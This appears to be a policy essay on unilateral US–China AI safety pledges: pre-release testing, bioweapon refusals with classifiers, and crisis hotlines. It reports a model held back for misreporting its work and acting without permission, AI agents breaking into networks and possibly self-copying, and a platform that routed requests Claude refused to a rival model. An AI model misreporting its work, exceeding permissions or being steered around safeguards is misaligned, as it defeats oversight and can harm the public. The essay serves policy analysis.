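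These sums are small for companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment. Even $10 million a year is one ten-thousandth of $100 billion. Computing time matters more, because chips that run tests can't serve customers or train new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a laboratory uses 50 per cent of its computing for making models more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. If that laboratory doubled the safety share by taking computing only from capability work, capability work would lose a tenth of its computing. Testing before release would normally need only a fraction of that amount.

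Delay is usually the biggest drawback of testing a model before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, which the White House reviewed with developers in August, under which a company can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. METR's assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took about as long, from 16 February to 16 March. The assessment examined models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, so it didn't have to delay a launch.

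In practice, testers often get much less time. Some told Axios in July that they had days where they once had weeks, as American companies raced to get models to market. Those companies are largely racing one another. If Google loses customers because it spends a month testing, many will go to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the United States loses little. Google would avoid most of that loss if every American company also tested for a month. The companies would still lose ground to China, but a delay of at most a few weeks is unlikely to outweigh the benefits of testing.

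### When a model fails

A company that has promised only to test its models can still release whatever it likes, so the pledge is easy to keep. If it has also promised to hold back a model that fails, keeping the pledge may mean losing customers or a technical lead.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, according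 to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

No agreement with China required any of this. OpenAI was under pressure at home, and its president was due at the White House the next day, but it also had a commercial reason to wait, since few businesses want an assistant that misreports its own work. Much of the benefit of holding back such a model goes to the developer and its customers, whatever Chinese companies release.

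A promise to withhold a model for as long as it remains dangerous is harder to keep when the danger is misuse, unless the country has a comfortable lead. Suppose an American model fails a pre-release test because it is too good at breaking into computers. If Chinese companies are a year behind, withholding it gives defenders a year to repair their systems. If a Chinese company will release an equally capable model next month, criminals can use that one, and the American company has given up its sales for four weeks of protection. As the lead narrows, withholding the model provides less protection and hurts the company's competitive position more.

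Developers can often release a dangerous model with safeguards instead of withholding it entirely. On 9 June, two months after it withheld Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. A developer gives up much less by pledging to release a dangerous model only with safeguards than by pledging never to release it, though the weaker pledge is only as effective as the safeguards.

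Companies also have a reason not to test their models too thoroughly. A test that finds a danger leaves a written record, and lawyers may later ask why the company ignored it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit and a New York Times report, based on company emails, that it had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company may be sensible to fear such records, but its country is still better off knowing about the dangers.

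### What each side already does

Companies in both countries have promised to test their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to look for severe risks, set limits that their models should not cross and plan what to do if one did. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the two texts share some identical language. Both commit companies to *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to openness about what models can do.

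The Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models, but the Seoul text emphasizes red lines, and what happens if a model reaches them, much more. The Chinese signatories thus committed less clearly to the more demanding part of the pledge. Singer suggests that Beijing didn't want to seem to overregulate an industry it was relying on for growth. The Chinese promise still has some official standing, because the think tank that announced it belongs to the industry ministry.

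China also requires developers to register their models and have them tested, under a system its regulators have built over the past four years (Sheehan, 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). The early rules were meant to control what AI spread online. A model can pass a censor's test and still be very useful to a hacker, so compulsory testing in China doesn't show that anyone has checked for the worst dangers. But Sheehan finds that the system didn't dramatically slow innovation, which is some evidence that a country can require tests and still compete.

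American testing has remained voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation said it would evaluate models before release under renegotiated Biden-era agreements with companies, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In August the White House met developers to discuss its framework for the most advanced models. Smaller laboratories were annoyed that it had not published the framework (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The threshold for government testing is classified. This secrecy needn't weaken the tests, but it gives Beijing little information about what Washington checks.

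The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for Xi and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

The companies that signed the Accord promised to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give the responsible staff enough authority. An external auditor will check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board will read the auditors' reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies were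 already doing some of these things. None of the steps in their article obliges a company to hold back a model that fails.

Under deadlines set on 3 December, each company is to form a safety team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board review by the same date. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

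The companies didn't make any of this conditional on China, and Trump said the same day that he still saw little reason to cooperate with Beijing.

### Whether companies keep their promises

The best evidence comes from eight voluntary commitments on AI, including internal and external red-teaming, that the Biden White House persuaded fifteen companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the question described.

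The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum all scored at least 60 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model files against theft, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so they probably understate what companies did. Companies have good reason not to publish every detail of how they protect their files, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. A company with a high score may have tested its models for commercial reasons and would have done so without a pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they changed because of it. None of the sixteen companies was Chinese, so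 Washington can't use the study to judge how far to trust the promises of December 2024.

Vague wording makes some promises almost impossible to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of zero on stating how often it would test. The developer had written that it would "typically" repeat its evaluations as a model neared the end of training. The Accord's auditors could be stricter, but unless they publish their findings, outsiders will face the same difficulty as Wang and colleagues.

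### Sharing test methods

Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, which is a different commitment from testing one's own models. It requires a country to share its practices with its rival, and a country that does so alone gets nothing in return except, perhaps, a safer rival.

Sheehan imagines a technique that makes a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Suppose Chinese models would otherwise cause four serious accidents a year that affect other countries. If "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents, the technique prevents one a year. If Chinese capability doubles every year, a 2 percent gain is worth about ten days of progress. Most governments would accept that trade unless they cared a great deal about relative gains.

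Telling a language model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do. It also made models much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses this example to explain why elicitation methods, which draw out a model's abilities, are sensitive. Even a scoring system can help a rival, because an engineer who wants to build a dangerous ability can use the score to measure progress.

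"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" assesses whether working with a rival on four kinds of technical work would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification and protocols are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | Example | Main risk | Easier to share? |
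|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | checking how much computing a training run used | inspectors see sensitive hardware, or a partner builds in a hidden way to cheat | yes |
| Protocols | agreed procedures for managing dangerous models | a country pushes standards that favour its own companies | yes |
| Infrastructure | shared computers and research software | a partner tampers with them or uses them to build stronger models | no |
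| Evaluations | test tasks and elicitation methods | a partner learns how to improve its models, or learns national secrets | no |

The categories are broad, and Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out work in the last two. Rivals could safely compare tests for false or biased answers. They could also share general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, without sharing the dangerous tasks that run on it. Sharing a test of whether a model could attack the American power grid would be riskier, because anyone who reads it may learn where the grid is weak.

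In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. Similarly, American testers could tell Chinese officials which dangers they look for and how a bad result affects a release, while keeping the tasks, elicitation methods and scores secret. If China shared nothing in return, the United States would have lost very little.

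Negotiations need someone who knows where that line lies. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to send both senior officials and technical experts, and to keep export controls off the agenda. The tariff negotiators are now in charge of the Dialogue, so keeping trade separate from AI will take some discipline.

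## Refusing to help non-state actors make biological weapons

Officials who compare testing practices will eventually have to discuss what a developer should do when a model turns out to be good at biology. Bessent's "protocol" of May 2026 was meant to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A promise not to help them make biological weapons would be the easiest part of the protocol for either country to keep on its own.

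Contagious diseases spread across borders, so if an American model helps a terrorist cell abroad start an epidemic, Americans could catch the disease within weeks. Safeguards on American models lower that risk even if Chinese companies have none, so the United States receives much of the benefit *b*.

The competitive loss *r* is close to zero because the pledge only concerns non-state actors. American government scientists can still use the same models without the restrictions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has this kind of access, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of three leading American models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Neither government would be giving up a lawful weapon either, since both have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons.

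### Nixon's decision in 1969

The United States gave up its biological weapons without waiting for its rival to do the same. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stockpile and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines and detectors. The U.S. State Department's official history calls this the president's "unilateral decision".

The United States renounced its offensive biological weapons programme for several reasons, some of them political. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government papers. Charles Yost, the ambassador to the United Nations, warned in a letter that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled, according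 to a document summary in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The White House also hoped to get the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) also cites bureaucratic and personal factors.

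In public, Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An army that spread a disease could infect its own soldiers and allies. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, so it had little need for germ weapons as a deterrent.

Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. His order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, renounced only their first use and kept a chemical programme to deter other countries from using such weapons and to retaliate if they did. In effect, he judged that the United States could give up biological weapons without waiting for its rival to do the same, but not chemical weapons.

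The Soviet Union later joined the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly violated it by running a huge weapons programme. An American stockpile would not have protected anyone from Soviet germs, but the vaccines and detectors that Nixon kept might have. A government that refuses to help terrorists gives up even less than Nixon did, because it doesn't have to destroy anything.

### How the safeguards work and what they cost

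Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways to persuade it to answer. Companies therefore add *classifiers*, separate programs that check questions and answers and stop the model when a conversation becomes dangerous. Companies can also check who is behind an account and close it if the user keeps asking for forbidden help. Much of the knowledge used to make biological weapons is also useful for making vaccines, so a company can give biologists fuller access after checking who they are and where they work.

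Anthropic turned on stronger protections of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company called the step precautionary, since it had no proof that the model could help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic has also published the most useful figures on the drawbacks of these safeguards. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier for questions and another for answers, and was named after its "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and block. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent, a serious expense for a company with millions of customers.

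A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that needs much less compute. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity as it writes, which takes almost no extra compute because the model already produces that activity. The detector sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second classifier, which checks each answer together with the question. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Some of these were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the share of queries wrongly flagged was even smaller.

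The new system needs 3.5 per cent of the computing the older classifiers needed. If those classifiers added about 24 per cent to the cost of running a model, as in the 2025 paper, the new system would add about 0.8 per cent. This estimate is rough because the two papers tested different models. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing for its customers would pay about $8 million a year for the new system.

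The cheaper system was also harder to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, a rate roughly a quarter of the older system's. No tester found a trick that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. But expert attackers with automated tools had broken an intermediate version, so a determined and skilled group might break this one too.

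Getting past a classifier can also make the model less useful to an attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two known tricks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32 per cent with the other.

Average refusal rates are low, but biologists run into the safeguards far more often than other customers. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of automated screening for dangerous biological designs, gave three Claude models a mixture of harmless sequences and toxins to assess. The table shows how often each model refused to engage.

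| Model | Refused harmless sequences | Refused toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |

If a model refuses more than a third of a laboratory's harmless requests, the laboratory will look for another supplier, possibly a Chinese one. This is the most likely way for the pledge to cause a competitive loss. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet 5 and far fewer harmless sequences, so a developer can avoid much of that loss without giving up much protection.

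Vetted access can reduce it further. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse the right biological requests, sorts requests by danger and recommends different access for different users. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests models on multi-step biological work, recommends blocking everyone from the most dangerous ability it measured and giving tiered access to the others.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) goes further and concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. One researcher in the report used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme, largely with medical aims. The classifier let most of the work through, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. No classifier can reliably tell from a technical question whether an expert is planning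 a medicine or a poison, but a company that knows its customer has more evidence to judge by.

### How much models help novices

If models gave a novice no real help, the safeguards would have nothing to prevent. Early studies found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, too small to rule out chance. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. Many of the studies were small. The list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and "uplift" is the field's word for the help a model adds.)

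Models then became much better at answering questions about biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Researchers needed a laboratory trial to see whether novices could turn such answers into results.

The largest public trial of this kind is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the models ran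 without their safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Researchers would have needed several hundred people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

Other results in the trial give some reason to think the models helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before failing. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. However, both groups named YouTube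 as their most helpful resource, and the people with AI had less faith in AI at the end than near the beginning.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biological problems that required no laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not using the models' full ability.

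One explanation for the gap between the two studies is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing laboratory work. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

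In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They work in biosecurity and have long laboratory experience, but their claim is an expert judgement rather than a measurement. The low completion rates in the trial suggest that even basic skills take novices a long time to learn.

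The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial comparing two open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The American company Reflection asked 20 people without a scientific education to write a laboratory plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They had five hours and no other help, and an expert graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for about 85 per cent of that group's total.

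Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The many zero results support that, but the trial had no comparison group working without a model, and a success rate of one in ten would matter a great deal if it held up among thousands of users. Leading developers are more cautious about their own products. According to *BioTIER*, OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as "High" for biological and chemical risk and gives it extra protection.

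### When an attacker can switch models

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a request, close an account or correct a mistake in its safeguards, but it can't do any of this for an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Attackers who are refused by one model can therefore look for another that will answer.

Suppose 100 would-be attackers look for help from AI in a year. Without safeguards, 60 of them would use models such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the other 40 would use open-weight models. If safeguards turn away all 60, and 70 per cent of those switch to an unguarded open-weight model, 42 of the 60 still get help and the safeguards stop the other 18.

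Whether stopping 18 of the 100 attempts is worth the money depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose the safeguards cost the United States $500 million a year, including the cost of delayed research, and an epidemic would cost it $10 trillion. The safeguards pay for themselves if they lower the yearly chance of an epidemic by at least one in 20,000. If all 100 attempts are equally dangerous and the safeguards stop 18 of them, the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic would have to be at least one in 3,600 without them. The table shows how that threshold changes, again with invented numbers.

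| Situation | Would use a guarded model | Switch | Stopped | Yearly risk at which safeguards pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 60 | 42 | 18 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Switching is harder | 60 | 24 | 36 | 1 in 7,200 |
| More attackers start with open-weight models | 30 | 21 | 9 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Everyone switches | 60 | 60 | 0 | never |

In the last row the pledge fails the test, because the country spends $500 million and gets nothing for it. But the loss is about $1.50 per American and would hardly change the country's position against China. A government unsure how many attackers would switch is risking a small loss for a chance of preventing a catastrophe.

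Counting people also understates the benefit, because those who switch usually get a weaker model. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from the previous December. If an open-weight model gives half as much help as the best models, the 42 people who switch get as much help as 21 people would have got from the best models. The safeguards then reduce help by as much as stopping 39 of the original 60 people would, instead of 18. The advantage is temporary, since open-weight models will probably reach today's frontier within a year, but it gives governments time to prepare vaccines and tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

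There is already one clear case of switching. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

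Another researcher, who was working on bird flu, kept using Claude, but only its weakest models, because the classifiers blocked this work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weakest models mainly gave clerical help. In this case the safeguards reduced Claude's contribution to the research but didn't stop it.

The people in both cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Some had links to military or state institutions, so a pledge about non-state actors might not cover them. A lone attacker would probably find it harder to build a fallback system, but may not need one if they can download a permissive model for free. The 70 per cent in the example is a guess, and we can't calculate a measured rate from these cases to replace it.

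### Safeguards in open-weight models

The benefit of the pledge therefore depends partly on how well open-weight models refuse. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on *BioTIER*, which has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The three models that refused the most high-risk requests were all American. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 per cent, Beam 64.6 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3 per cent. The rest, which included all eight Chinese models but also an American one, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, each refused 35.9 per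 cent or less.

Reflection has an interest in making Beam look safe, though it used another organisation's test and reported that a competitor did better. American and Chinese models do differ, but the problem isn't confined to China, since even Muse Glimmer answered more than a fifth of the requests it should have refused. Refusing more of the dangerous requests also needn't make a model much less useful to scientists. Beam answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless questions, and the others answered between 97.7 and 100 per cent.

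Refusal rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta claimed a 98 per cent refusal rate on bioweapons for its model Muse Spark. If Washington and Beijing ever set a minimum rate, they would also have to agree on the test.

An open-weight model's refusal rate applies only to the version its developer released. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can retrain it or otherwise remove its refusals, often cheaply. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse a model.

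Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested this on models that work with proteins. Filtering left most other abilities intact while weakening the dangerous ones, but further training could sometimes restore them. Filtering makes misuse harder, which may be enough to stop a novice but probably not a well-funded group.

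American negotiators wouldn't have to persuade Beijing that the danger exists, because official Chinese guidance already recognizes it. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Two months earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI had published a risk framework for developers that also covers biological misuse. Neither document binds companies, though, and many Chinese developers seem to have done little about the danger, judging by their models' refusal rates.

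A country could ask developers to train refusals into open-weight models and filter the training data, and it would lose little by doing so alone. It could also ask them not to release the weights of a dangerous model at all, which would protect people better because nobody can recall a model after release. But a country would lose more by asking for this alone, since customers and attackers could turn to the rival's models instead.

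## Crisis hotlines

A crisis hotline is for the hours after a dangerous AI incident that testing and safeguards failed to prevent, when officials in one country are trying to work out whether the other has attacked them. It is a *confidence-building measure*, a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's weapons or AI models.

### What a working line needs

The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 used teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent over a wire, not the red telephone shown in films. Text gave leaders time to think, and interpreters didn't have to translate a heated conversation live. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other side translated the message when it arrived.

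The operators encoded every message with a paper tape of random characters that they used only once. Nobody without the matching tape could read or fake a message. Each country delivered its tapes through its embassy. The coding machines were a commercial model, so neither government had to show the other its secret equipment. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, often passages of literature, to confirm that the machines worked and that someone was awake at the other end.

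A hotline also has to reach someone who can make decisions. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message at the start of the Six-Day War in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the American end was in the Pentagon, not the White House. His staff had to arrange a connection to the president that morning. The officers on duty need permission to reply, too, because otherwise the caller has to wait until someone senior has woken up, read the file and agreed on an answer.

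### The first hours of an AI incident

Suppose that at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday in Beijing (2 p.m. on Monday in Washington), engineers at a Chinese power company find an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, inside the network that controls their substations. The agent is collecting passwords, and its traffic comes from rented servers in Virginia.

An intrusion that appears to come from the United States could be an American military operation, a criminal using a stolen account, or a third country routing its attack through Virginia to hide its origin. It could also be a company's test gone wrong, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts similar break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June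 2026.

At 3:40 the Chinese duty officer sends a short text with the time of the discovery and the addresses of the servers. The officer asks whether the agent is American and whether Washington can stop it, but doesn't have to reveal how the engineers found the agent. Five minutes later American staff confirm that they have the message and promise an answer within the hour, so Beijing knows that somebody is working on the problem.

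The American desk calls the servers' owner, which identifies the customer as an AI developer running a test. At 4:35 the desk tells Beijing that the developer will shut the agent down at 4:50. At 4:50 the Chinese engineers see the traffic stop. Beijing is disconnecting part of the grid and putting its cyber units on alert as a precaution, and it tells the American desk so that analysts who notice the activity don't mistake it for preparation for an attack. The two desks agree to exchange messages again at 8:00.

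The calls haven't proved the intrusion was an accident, because a military unit could also have stopped its agent and blamed a company. But it is over, and Beijing has less reason to hit back before it knows more. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere and kept going, the engineers would have seen that too, and both governments would have known the developer had lost control of it.

Hours matter because a cyberattack on civilian systems can look like the start of a more serious attack. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that an intruder might reach networks that also serve military or nuclear command. She adds that the 2022 American nuclear policy review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks.

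A hotline would help less with mistakes that officials don't know they are making. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to help write an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

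Officers who believed that report had no reason to call Beijing. China would have denied the claim whether or not it was true, and a call might have given the crew time to hide the cargo. The hotline would have become useful if the Americans had boarded the ship and found nothing, because Washington would then have needed to explain quickly that it had made a mistake and wasn't starting a blockade.

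### A pledge that needs someone to answer

A country can staff its end of a hotline without the other's help. Keeping one post filled day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people working 1,700 hours each. Keeping a duty officer, a translator and a technical analyst on shift at all times would therefore take about 16 people. At $250,000 a person, the staff would cost $4 million a year.

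Keeping a crisis hotline sacrifices almost no competitive advantage. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington against signing any enforceable limits on American AI companies, yet it counts crisis channels among the aims that wouldn't constrain American development.

A hotline is of little use if the rival ignores it, whereas testing protects the country that does it regardless of what the rival does. If Beijing never answered or called, Washington would spend $4 million a year for almost nothing. Strictly, the pledge would then not be worth keeping, though the loss would be about one cent per American each year.

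But no government can know that its rival will never answer. Suppose the chance of a serious AI crisis in any year is one in 50, the chance that Beijing answers is one in four, and the chance that its answer prevents a disaster is one in ten. The desk then has a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing a disaster each year, so it pays for itself if the disaster would cost at least $8 billion, which is less than the cost of one American aircraft carrier.

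The desk also has some domestic value. To answer a Chinese message at night, its staff need a list of who at each large developer and cloud company can shut down an agent. That list would be just as useful for responding to an Australian caller.

Promising to staff a line is a much smaller commitment than promising to always use it, because a country can answer every call and still decide for itself when to make one. In the example, China told the Americans that the power company had found the agent. If the agent had been part of a military operation, that message would have given its operators time to cover their tracks.

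### The Washington–Moscow line

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 persuaded both superpowers that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, depended on a messenger to collect his telegrams. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes his recollection that the embassy could only pray the man wouldn't "stop to chat on the way with some girl". American staff needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

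In December 1962, the United States circulated a paper on reducing the risk that accident, miscalculation or failure of communication would lead to war. The paper noted how easily one country can misread another's behaviour. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the 1963 hotline agreement to that paper.

The hotline's best documented success came in the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier planes towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Soviet ships were nearby, and without the message their commanders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

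Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A hotline carries threats as quickly as reassurances, but a prompt, clear threat may be less dangerous than one that arrives late or that officials have to guess at.

Leaders used the line in later crises too, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. In 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled arms-control messages since the late 1980s. American officials later said the White House had used this channel on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering with the presidential election eight days later. The warning arrived, but it is hard to say whether it changed what Russia did.

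### The Washington–Beijing lines

The United States and China set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. The two militaries have usually arranged calls on the defence line in advance, which makes it less useful in an emergency.

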